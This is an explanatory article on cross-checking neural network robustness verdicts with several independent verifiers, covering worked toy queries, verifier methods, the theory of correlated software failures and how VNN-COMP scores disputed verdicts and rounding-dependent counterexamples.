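# Cross-checking neural network robustness verdicts with dissimilar verifiers

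## What does a neural network verifier decide, and what is a cross-check?

A neural network is a function with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers test a network by running it on inputs and checking the outputs, but this gives no certainty about the inputs they didn't run. This matters because a change too small for a person to notice can make the network put an image in a different class. A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that the network's output stays acceptable for every input in a region, which usually contains infinitely many. Since 2020, developers have compared their verifiers in a yearly contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,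 2026) lists thirteen tools in the latest round.

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some have returned wrong verdicts. One proposed safeguard is a cross-check, in which the user runs two or more separately developed verifiers on the same question, compares their verdicts, and trusts a proof only if a second verifier reaches the same verdict.

### The robustness query

Take a classifier N that turns an input x into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Choose an input x₀ that the network classifies correctly, as class c, and a distance ε. The robustness query is whether

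N_c(x) > N_j(x) for every other class j and every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The bars with the infinity sign measure the largest change to any single coordinate, so for a photograph the region contains every picture whose pixel values each differ from the original's by at most ε. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024) give essentially this definition in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* and explain why it is so local. Nobody knows how to specify the set of all pixel arrays that show a pedestrian, so the definition uses the neighbourhood of one known picture instead.

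In general, a query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, which need not be about classes. For example, the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, take five physical quantities as inputs. One standard query for them is whether the score for "clear of conflict" stays at or below 1500 whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

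### A query worked by hand

A network small enough to work through on paper illustrates what a verifier does. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B. The hidden neurons use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

h₁ = ReLU(4x − 4), h₂ = ReLU(2x + 4)

score of A = h₁ + 7, score of B = h₂

Let x₀ = 0 and ε = 2. At x = 0 the scores are 7 and 4, so the network outputs A. Does A have the higher score for every x between −2 and 2?

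The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation. It uses the limits on one layer's values to compute limits for the next. Here 4x − 4 lies between −12 and 4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 4. The other neuron's input, 2x + 4, lies between 0 and 8, and so does h₂. A's score is therefore between 7 and 11, and B's is between 0 and 8. These ranges allow B to score 8 while A scores 7, so the lower bound on the margin (A's score minus B's) is −1 and the verdict is "unknown". In fact B scores 8 only at x = 2, where A scores 11, but interval arithmetic doesn't track which values occur together.

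Splitting the query settles it. Only h₁ causes trouble, because its ReLU can receive both positive and negative inputs. Verification researchers call such a neuron unstable.

- If x ≥ 1, then h₁ = 4x − 4, and the margin is (4x + 3) − (2x + 4) = 2x − 1, which is at least 1.
- If x < 1, then h₁ = 0, and the margin is 7 − (2x + 4) = 3 − 2x, which is more than 1.

A wins in both cases, so the verdict is "holds".

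If the constant 7 is changed to 5, the network still classifies x = 0 as A, by 5 to 4. The intervals still overlap, so the first pass again returns "unknown", which is compatible with either verdict. But at x = 1 the scores are 5 for A and 6 for B, so the verdict is "violated", with x = 1 as the counterexample.

With n unstable neurons, there can be 2ⁿ cases. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that splitting every unstable neuron guarantees an answer, because each case is then linear. But this takes too much computation on a large network, and one of the networks in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. Most of the ingenuity in verifier design therefore goes into computing bounds tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

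### The three verdicts and the evidence behind them

Tools print the verdicts under different names. In the competition, the query file describes a counterexample, so "unsat" means that no input fits the description and the property holds, while "sat" means that the property is violated. PyRAT, the tool by Lemesle and colleagues, prints True, False, Unknown or Timeout. For a cross-check, a timeout counts as "unknown".

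A verifier is sound if it never returns "holds" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if, with enough time, it would settle every query it supports. Interval arithmetic without splitting is sound but incomplete, as is the method of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition. SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, computes bounds once or twice and then stops, even if the query is unsettled. SobolBox, another entry, estimates the range of the outputs from sampled points and returns "unsat" if the estimate excludes a violation. In the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, SobolBox's developer calls these results high-confidence but unsound. A "holds" from SobolBox therefore rests on an estimate rather than a proof, but a results file uses the same word for both.

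Both properties describe the method rather than its implementation. *DelBugV* (Elsaleh and Katz, 2023) observes that verification techniques are typically sound in theory, but bugs in their implementations still produce wrong answers. Users would therefore like some evidence for a verdict, and the evidence available differs greatly between verdicts.

A verdict of "violated" normally comes with a counterexample. Anyone who has the network can replay it by running the network on that input and looking at the scores, without knowing how the verifier found it. A verdict of "holds" is a claim about infinitely many inputs, and the verifier normally gives no evidence for it.

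The verifier could also return a proof of its verdict. For the toy network, a full proof fits in two lines. Suppose B catches up with A somewhere. In the first case, 2x − 1 ≤ 0 and x ≥ 1, which together give 1 ≤ 0. In the second, 3 − 2x ≤ 0 and x < 1, which is also impossible. A small independent program could check those lines without trusting the verifier. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) work with proofs of this kind, each a tree of case splits with a contradiction between linear inequalities at every leaf. They count only a handful of attempts to make verifiers produce such proofs, which tend to be extremely large. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) attributes their size to the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The best algorithm of Isac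 and colleagues shrinks proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and adds 7% to 20% to the verification time. However, it applies to one proof-producing verifier, and most verifiers don't produce proofs.

Cross-checking is therefore useful almost exclusively for "holds" verdicts. A user can check a claimed violation by replaying the counterexample, without a second verifier. When a verifier claims a proof but provides no certificate, the user must either trust the result or run another verifier.

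### Four ways to reach a verdict

The tools a cross-check would combine go about the task differently, and the toy query can show how.

Marabou, from groups at Stanford University, the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and elsewhere, is a constraint solver. It searches for a counterexample, meaning an x between −2 and 2 for which B's score is at least A's. The weighted sums in the network become linear equations, and each ReLU becomes a separate constraint. In the basic scheme, a linear-programming solver first ignores the ReLU constraints. If this easier problem has no solution, the condition holds. If the solver finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU constraints, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise Marabou picks a ReLU, splits the problem into two cases by the sign of that ReLU's input, and repeats the process on each. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes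 a newer default search that minimises the total amount by which an assignment violates the ReLU constraints. The procedure is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks, and Marabou can optionally write the certificates described above, though only with some of its features switched on.

α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois and first in the 2026 competition, combines bound propagation with branch and bound. It carries linear formulas from the output back to the input instead of plain intervals, so it keeps track of values that rise and fall together. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the key step: below an unstable ReLU one may draw the line αz with any slope α from 0 to 1. In the toy network this gives h₁ ≥ α(4x − 4), and the margin is then at least α(4x − 4) + 3 − 2x. With α = 0 the lowest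 value is −1, no better than intervals. With α = ½ the x cancels and the bound is 1 everywhere, which proves the query without a single split. The tool looks for good slopes by gradient ascent. Where the bounds still fall short it splits the query and bounds the pieces, tens of thousands at a time on a graphics processor.

NNV, a MATLAB tool from Vanderbilt University, works forwards and computes the set of outputs the network can reach. It represents sets as star sets. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set by a centre c, some directions v₁, …, vₘ and a list of linear inequalities; the set contains every point c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ whose coefficients satisfy the inequalities. A linear layer changes only the centre and the directions, so that step is exact. An unstable ReLU splits the star in two. In the toy network the split is at x = 1, and the two stars are the two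 cases worked out earlier. *NNV* (2020) classes this exact analysis as sound and complete. It classes a second analysis, which needs less computation but over-approximates the reachable set, as sound only. For networks too large for either analysis, the latest version adds a mode that samples inputs and gives a probabilistic guarantee, so that mode cannot supply a second proof in a cross-check.

PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, uses abstract interpretation. This technique, from the analysis of ordinary software, replaces the exact set of possible values with a simpler shape that certainly contains it, then carries that shape through the program. PyRAT's main shape is the zonotope, in which each neuron's value is a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that range from −1 to 1. Because neurons share the unknowns, x − x comes out as 0, whereas intervals with x in [−1, 1]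 would give [−2, 2]. In the toy query, x = 2e₁. The standard zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU gives h₁ = 2e₁ + 0.5 + 1.5e₂, where e₂ is a new unknown for the approximation error. The margin becomes 3.5 − 2e₁ + 1.5e₂, and its lowest value is 0. This bound is tighter than the −1 from intervals but does not exclude a tie, so the verdict stays "unknown" until PyRAT splits the query. Lemesle and colleagues describe PyRAT with branch and bound as complete for ReLU networks.

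A bug in the code for α's slope would have no obvious counterpart in code that splits star sets, and a cross-check relies on such differences. The families do overlap, though. Marabou, for instance, also propagates bounds before and during its search, and some tools share libraries.

### One question in two files

Two verdicts are comparable only if they answer the same question. The field has settled on a pair of file formats for this. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores the network, as a graph of operations with their weights. VNN-LIB stores the rest of the query, the input region and the condition on the output. In the syntax of VNN-LIB 2.0, leaving out the line that gives the version, the toy query reads:

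```
(declare-network toy
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))

(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (<= Y[0] Y[1]))
```

Y[0] is A's score and Y[1] is B's, so the last line describes the failure, in which A's score is no longer higher than B's. The word "real" means the verifier may treat values as exact real numbers, although the deployed network will use rounded floating-point arithmetic.

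Neither format defines the question as precisely as one would wish. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that solvers implemented incompatible variants. Version 1.0 also gave users no way to specify whether a query meant real or floating-point numbers. Version 2.0 supplies a grammar, types and a mathematical definition of what each query means. Daggitt (2025) announced it in December 2025, along with ready-made parsers, in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and every regular benchmark in the 2026 competition came with a version in the new format. ONNX still has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of what a network file computes. According to Roy and colleagues, a working group formed in 2024 to write one for a subset of the format has announced no release date. Two verifiers can therefore,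 in principle, read the same file and analyse slightly different functions.

### What a pair of verdicts means

With two tools and three verdicts there are six combinations, if the order of the tools does not matter.

| Verdicts | Outcome | What the user has |
|---|---|---|
| holds, holds | confirmation | A confirmed verdict, wrong only if both tools err on this query |
| holds, violated | contradiction | At least one wrong tool, and an input to replay |
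| violated, violated | agreed violation | Two inputs to replay; they may differ, and one valid one is enough |
| holds, unknown | one answer | A proof from one tool, unconfirmed |
| violated, unknown | one answer | An input to replay |
| unknown, unknown | no answer | Nothing about the network |

Elsaleh and Katz note that when two verifiers contradict each other, one of them must have answered "violated". That tool has to supply an input that anyone can run through the network, which helps resolve the disagreement.

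When one tool returns "holds" and the other returns "unknown", the second verdict adds no support to the first. A results table can easily record this pair as a success because the verdicts don't conflict. However, the second tool has only run out of time or precision, and it would also have returned "unknown" on many queries that do have a counterexample. In the toy example, interval arithmetic returned "unknown" for both the robust network and the fragile one.

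The same tools can also form a portfolio, which starts several solvers on one query and takes the first answer that any of them returns. Suppose one verifier settles 80 of 100 queries, another settles 70, and 60 queries are settled by both. A portfolio of the two would answer 90 queries, while a cross-check could confirm at most 60. However, the portfolio is exposed to both tools' bugs, because it accepts a false "holds" from either one if that answer arrives first. A false "holds" survives the cross-check only if both tools make the mistake on the same query.

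Marabou has a portfolio mode in which each worker tries to solve the same query with a different random seed. Waiting for all the workers to finish and comparing their verdicts might expose an error that depends on the seed. But every worker runs the same code, so a bug in how that code reads the network file would affect them all.

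## How much does a second verifier reduce the chance of an undetected error?

How often a cross-check misses a false "holds" verdict depends on how often each verifier errs and how often both err on the same query.

### If the errors were independent

Only a query with a counterexample can produce a false "holds", so it makes sense to count errors as a share of those queries. Suppose verifiers A and B each return a false "holds" on one in a thousand of them. If the errors are independent, meaning that an error by A doesn't change the chance of an error by B, both err on one in a million of these queries (0.001 × 0.001).

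Engineers have long used this multiplication for hardware, where similar parts wear out at different times. But a program that fails on an input will usually fail on it every time until someone fixes the fault, so a second copy adds little protection. In the late 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which N teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. All N programs run on each input, and a voter takes the majority answer. The benefit depends on whether these programs fail independently.

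When two verifiers fail on the same input, the error is harder to detect than when two programs that compute a number do. Two programs that compute an angle can give different wrong angles, and a voter will detect the mismatch. But if two verifiers both give a false proof, both print "holds", and the user sees a confirmed verdict.

### Queries that are hard for every tool

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing programs separately does not make their errors independent. Their model randomly draws a query x from the mix that users pose and a tool from an imaginary population of all the tools that separate teams might write for the job. Let θ(x) be the share of that population that errs on x. Each tool either errs on x or doesn't, and θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn one errs.

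The result takes four steps.

1. A random tool errs on a random query with probability E[θ], the average of θ over the queries.
2. Now fix one query x and draw two tools separately. The chance that both err on x is θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².
3. Averaging over the queries gives the chance that two random tools err together on a random query, E[θ²].
4. The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Therefore

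P(both err) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result for independent errors. The variance adds to this unless θ has the same value on practically every query. So separately developed tools err independently, on average, only if practically all queries are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

They explain the result with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, because the coins share the condition even though neither influences the other.

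With verifiers the gap can be much larger. Let θ be 0.5 on 1% of queries and 0.0001 on the rest.

- The average error rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0051.
- Independence would give a joint error rate of 0.0051², or about 0.000026.
- The true joint rate is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001², or about 0.0025, which is 96 times higher.

If A has erred, there is a 98% chance that the query is one of the hard ones, on which B errs half the time. The second verifier therefore halves the rate of undetected errors, whereas it would divide the rate by almost 200 if the two verifiers' errors were independent. A third verifier would halve the rate again.

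Even when programs rarely fail, assuming that they fail independently can overstate the reliability of a majority vote. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every program handles about 99% of inputs correctly, and at most 10% of programs fail on any other input. The average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Under the independence formula, five programs are enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under the correct formula it takes seventeen.

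Nobody has measured θ for neural network verifiers, but some kinds of query may be hard. Examples include queries whose network file contains an ambiguously defined operation, which can happen because ONNX has no formal semantics, and queries whose only counterexamples are near-ties between two scores, where rounding decides the outcome. The model is also optimistic in assuming that the teams work separately. Shared code creates further joint errors, as happened with a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library for bound propagation.

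### Tools that use different methods

Eckhardt and Lee draw both tools from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two teams use deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own population and its own difficulty function. The chance that both tools err on a fixed query is then θ_A(x)θ_B(x), and averaging gives

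P(both err) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if queries that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and both verifiers err on the same query less often than they would if their errors were independent. If the methods are the same, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's.

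In the worked example, the result is sensitive to how much the two methods' hard queries overlap. Suppose each method has its own set of hard queries, making up 1% of the total, and θ takes the same values as before. Each verifier's error rate then stays at 0.0051, and only the overlap between the two sets changes.

| Share of A's hard queries that are also hard for B | Rate at which both err | Compared with independence |
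|---|---|---|
| all | 0.0025 | 96 times higher |
| half | 0.00125 | 48 times higher |
| one tenth | 0.00025 | about 10 times higher |
| none | 0.000001 | about 26 times lower |

Two verifiers that share only a tenth of their hard queries err together ten times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Their joint error rate would match the independent rate only if the overlap fell to about 1%, the amount expected by chance.

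Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) conclude in *Modelling software design diversity* that combining two equally reliable methods should do better on average than using either one twice, but they saw no way to justify a claim of negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller had calculated a positive correlation from one set of experimental data and a negative correlation from another, but the negative result came from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which the 2001 paper describes as contrived.

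For verifiers, this is the argument for pairing Marabou's constraint solving with, for example, NNV's star sets, instead of combining two tools that propagate bounds. But the two tools' methods differ for only part of the work. Both tools must also read the network file, interpret the condition and do arithmetic with rounded numbers, and these steps are about as hard whichever algorithm a tool uses.

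These formulas average over tools that might have existed, whereas a user has two particular tools. Littlewood and colleagues give a version for that situation, which replaces each θ with a function that is 1 where the tool errs and 0 elsewhere. The joint error rate is again the product of the two error rates plus a covariance. In their example, which has four possible programs and five inputs, a randomly chosen pair fails together with probability 0.0037. But two of the programs fail on exactly the same inputs, with probability 0.0085, so pairing them gains nothing. Another program never fails on the same input as any of the others.

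### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students had instructions not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for every program so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults everywhere.

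Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already passed through several million tests. Six of the 27 never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The paper's test statistic implies that independent errors would have produced joint failures on only about 126 inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

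Pairs of programs differed widely in how often they failed together. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on all of the same inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Program 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 inputs, but never on the same input as any program from Virginia.

The specification did not cause these faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer considered an angle of zero but not one of 180 degrees. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Verifier developers risk similar mistakes because their programs also depend on geometry, case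 distinctions and rounding.

Redundancy reduced the average failure rate in the experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 0.004%. However, Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

Supporters of N-version programming objected, especially Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). One complaint was that the experiment measured a casual classroom process with too little testing, rather than N-version programming as UCLA practised it. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the published definition of the method, and that their programs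 failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates.

Avizienis and Lyu also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. But counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In Knight and Leveson's programs, faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the code, caused failures on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson also found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA team that included Kelly did test for it, using 20 programs from four universities, and also rejected it.

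Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority of programs failed, although a vote gives a wrong result only if the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that can't produce an answer has also failed. Joseph's objection doesn't apply to a cross-check of verifiers, because two false "holds" verdicts are always identical.

The experiment involved one problem, mostly inexperienced programmers and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other software. So the factor of ten between observed and expected joint failures can't be used as an estimate for verifiers. But the experiment does show that independence is not a safe default assumption, and that joint errors can occur without a bad specification, their most obvious cause.

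Until recently, the cost of writing a program many times discouraged this kind of experiment. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap and that people have begun generating many from one specification. But versions that all come from one model are draws from one population, so Eckhardt and Lee's variance term applies to them too.

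### When doubt is shared

An engineer with one confirmed verdict wants to know how confident to be in that particular claim, which is a slightly different question from how often two tools err. Safety assessors call an argument with two separate lines of evidence "two-legged". For example, one British defence standard suggests supporting a claim about software with a logical proof and separate statistical testing.

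Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, treat each leg as evidence that supports the claim only if certain assumptions are true. A cross-check matches their simplest case, in which both legs are proofs. If the assumptions of either leg are true, its proof is valid and so is the claim. The claim can therefore be false only if both sets of assumptions are false:

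P(claim is false) ≤ P(A's assumptions are false and B's assumptions are false).

A verifier's verdict assumes, among other things, that its code is correct for this query and that the query file describes the network and region the engineer has in mind. Verifiers with different code still read the same file. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the file is wrong and, separately, a 5% chance for each verifier that its own code errs. With one verifier, the chance of an undetected error is about 6%. With two, it falls to about 1.2% if their code errs independently. Adding more verifiers can't bring it below 1%, because none of them can detect a wrong file by answering the query in it.

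Bloomfield and Littlewood also give a numerical example with two statistical legs. Each leg would justify 90% confidence if its assumptions were certain, but they have a 10% chance of being false, so one leg alone justifies 81%. Two legs justify 85.5% if there is a 5% chance that both sets of assumptions are false, and 89.1% if that chance is 1%. If one set is false whenever the other is, confidence stays at 81%.

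Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled in more detail a proof leg combined with a testing leg. The proof relies on a specification, and the tests rely on an oracle, a procedure that judges whether each output is right. They assume pessimistically that a program always passes if the specification or the oracle is wrong. For one choice of numbers, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Using both reduces the doubt to 0.045, though multiplying the two doubts would give 0.014.

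How the doubts are connected can matter far more than how large they are. In another of their calculations, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt is 0.00022 if the oracle is right whenever the specification is wrong, but 0.098, more than 400 times larger, if the oracle is wrong in all those cases too.

In their model, a successful proof can also slightly reduce the confidence gained from successful testing when doubts about the specification and the oracle are very closely linked. The proof may have succeeded because the program is good or because the specification is wrong. Since a wrong specification lets everything pass, a success makes it somewhat more likely that the specification is wrong, which in turn casts doubt on the oracle. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this would happen with real experts and real systems. A similar but simpler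 problem arises with verifiers if a typing error puts a region's lower limit above its upper limit. The region then contains no inputs, so every condition holds for it, and two sound verifiers will immediately agree on "holds" for every query about it. Such easy agreement should prompt the engineer to check the file.

### What would have to be measured

Replacing these invented numbers with real ones would require queries whose correct answers are known, which most benchmarks don't supply. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) notes that, on hard queries, there is typically no way to tell whether a "holds" verdict is right if no tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to have counterexamples that standard searches miss, so researchers can recognise a false "holds". It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN,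 NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou.

If A gives n_A false "holds" verdicts on N such queries, B gives n_B, and both give one on the same n_AB queries, then B fails to expose a fraction n_AB/n_A of A's errors. The ratio N × n_AB/(n_A × n_B) compares the number of shared errors with the number expected if the tools erred independently, so independent errors would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio is 96 in the worked example where the same queries are hard for both tools, and above 1,000 for programs 8 and 20 in Knight and Leveson's experiment. A count of bugs per tool isn't enough to calculate either figure, because it doesn't include which queries both tools got wrong.

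Establishing that a joint error rate is small takes many queries. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and that one in ten thousand requires about 46,000. By the same rule, establishing the one-in-a-million rate from the hopeful calculation would take about 4.6 million queries with known counterexamples and no joint errors. A certification authority could hardly grant credit for that rate based on a few hundred queries.

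The queries must also resemble those that users pose, because E[θ²] depends on how often the hard ones turn up. *SoundnessBench* uses relatively small networks and data. Reporting joint errors separately for each type of network and operation would let users weight the results by their own mix. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If all developers correct their verifiers on the same public benchmarks, a low joint error rate on those benchmarks may be a poor guide to the rate on other queries.

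Finally, the chance that a confirmed verdict is wrong depends on two more quantities: the share π of the user's queries that have a counterexample, and the share h of the other queries that both tools prove. If j is the joint error rate, then

P(counterexample exists, given two "holds" verdicts) = πj / (πj + (1 − π)h).

Suppose a fifth of the queries have counterexamples. A single verifier with an error rate of 0.0051 that proves 80% of the robust queries is wrong in about one of every 630 "holds" verdicts. A pair with a joint error rate of 0.0025 that confirms 60% of the robust queries is wrong in about one of every 960. The pair makes half as many errors but confirms fewer robust queries, so the share of "holds" verdicts that are wrong falls by only about a third.

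## How is a disagreement between verifiers settled?

When one verifier returns "holds" and another returns "violated" on the same query, the user starts with the input that the second tool reports as a counterexample.

### Checking the reported input

The check takes three steps:

1. Compare the reported input with the region in the query file, one coordinate at a time.
2. Replay the input by running the network on it.
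3. Test whether the resulting scores break the condition.

In the fragile version of the toy network, A scores h₁ + 5, B scores h₂, and x lies between −2 and 2. A tool might report x = 1 as a counterexample. This input is in the region, and replaying it through the network gives 5 for A and 6 for B. The condition fails, so any "holds" verdict on this query is false, however many tools returned it.

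Now suppose the tool found x = 1 but a bug made it write x = 0 to its results file. Replay gives 5 for A and 4 for B, so the reported input isn't a counterexample and doesn't support the tool's answer. But the query still has a counterexample at x = 1, so the other tool's "holds" is false.

Rounding can make even the first step fail. Suppose the region's upper limit for some coordinate is 0.1. Many verifiers compute in single precision, which stores each number in 32 bits and rounds 0.1 to about 0.1000000015, just outside the region. A verifier that tests a point on the edge of the region may therefore report an input that an exact check rejects. Lowering the coordinate to the next storable value brings the input back inside, but the user then has to replay it again, because the scores may have changed.

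| Result of the check | The "violated" answer | The "holds" answer | The query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input in the region, condition broken | right | false | settled |
| Input in the region, condition intact | unsupported | untested | open |
| Input outside the region | unsupported | untested | open |
| Condition broken on some machines only | disputed | disputed | depends on whose arithmetic counts |

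### Does a failed replay support the other tool?

Elsaleh and Katz go further than this table. If the reported input fails the check, they declare the tool that answered "violated" faulty and use the other tool as the "oracle", the reference for later comparisons. Choosing a reference this way is reasonable when the counterexample is valid, because replay has confirmed that the reference is right on this query. When the counterexample is invalid, nothing has tested the tool that becomes the reference.

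Whether the rule picks the right tool depends on what is wrong with the tool that reports the violation. Some faulty tools report violations on robust queries. Most of the "holds" verdicts that contradict them will be correct, so the rule will usually be right. But a tool may also search correctly and then record its counterexamples incorrectly. It answers "violated" only when a counterexample exists, so every "holds" verdict that contradicts it is false, and the rule picks the wrong tool every time.

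Something like this happened to Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, in the 2026 competition. It had 955 wrong results, far more than any other entry. In the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Shriver attributes part of the poor performance to a last-minute bug that made counterexamples invalid when they were processed after the search. Agate earned no credit for any "violated" verdict, while α,β-CROWN earned credit for 1,182. Many of Agate's rejected answers were therefore probably correct verdicts with invalid counterexamples.

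The weakness matters less for debugging, which is the use Elsaleh and Katz have in mind. They need a query on which some tool demonstrably misbehaves, and an invalid counterexample provides one. An engineer who wants evidence about the network needs more, because one verifier's invalid counterexample doesn't support another's "holds" verdict. If the reported input narrowly fails to be a valid counterexample, the engineer may even have reason to trust the "holds" verdict less, since a near miss suggests that the query is close to the boundary between holding and failing.

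### How VNN-COMP scores a dispute

Competition organisers have to settle many disputes, usually without knowing the right answers. VNN-COMP accepts a tool's claim of a violation if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. Otherwise the "holds" verdict stands.

Counterexample files are supposed to contain both the input and the network's output for it, but some files lacked the outputs, and others gave values that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the program the organisers use to run networks. The rules didn't cover this case. The organisers decided to ignore all reported outputs and recompute them from the inputs, so a dispute can't be settled in a tool's favour because it miscalculated the outputs.

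A correct verdict of either kind earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong verdict loses 150. Answering therefore raises a tool's expected score whenever the answer has more than a 93.75% chance (150/160) of being right. On a small benchmark, one error can outweigh all the correct answers. In 2025 CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, answered eleven of twelve control-system queries correctly and one incorrectly, and finished with −40 points.

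Many errors lower a tool's final score little more than one error does, because the organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and any tool with a negative total gets 0. In 2025, SobolBox gave 10 correct answers and 33 wrong ones on one benchmark, for a total of −4,850 points. Its final score there was 0, which is what CORA got for a single mistake and what SobolBox would have got if it had not entered.

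The procedure for settling disputes developed gradually. The 2021 results contained enough contradictions and faulty counterexamples that Elsaleh and Katz based a debugging study on them. In 2022 the organisers introduced a standard file format for counterexamples and a fully automated evaluation, and they later raised the penalty for a wrong result. Editions before 2026 also allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small fixed tolerance. In 2025 the organisers discovered how much the results depended on that tolerance.

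### Counterexamples that worked on only one machine

While preparing the VNN-COMP 2025 results, the organisers found that some inputs broke the condition on one computer but not on another. Wu (2025) reported this to the competition's mailing list in November 2025, in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* attributes the problem to rounding errors that vary with the hardware, and notes that the organisers had not seen it in earlier rounds.

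Rounding varies because computers can do the same sum in different orders. In single precision, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore changes nothing, and subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. A network adds up many products in each layer, and different processors and software may add them in different orders. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change the predicted class when two classes have almost the same score.

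The organisers published two sets of results. One accepted a counterexample only if, when replayed, it violated the condition exactly. The other allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which greatly changed the results of five of the seven tools on the regular track.

| Tool | Wrong results, no tolerance | Wrong results, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Increase | Accepted "holds", no tolerance | Accepted "holds", tolerance 10⁻⁶ | Decrease |
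|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 | 1,122 | 740 | 382 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 | 926 | 908 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 | 747 | 728 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 2 |

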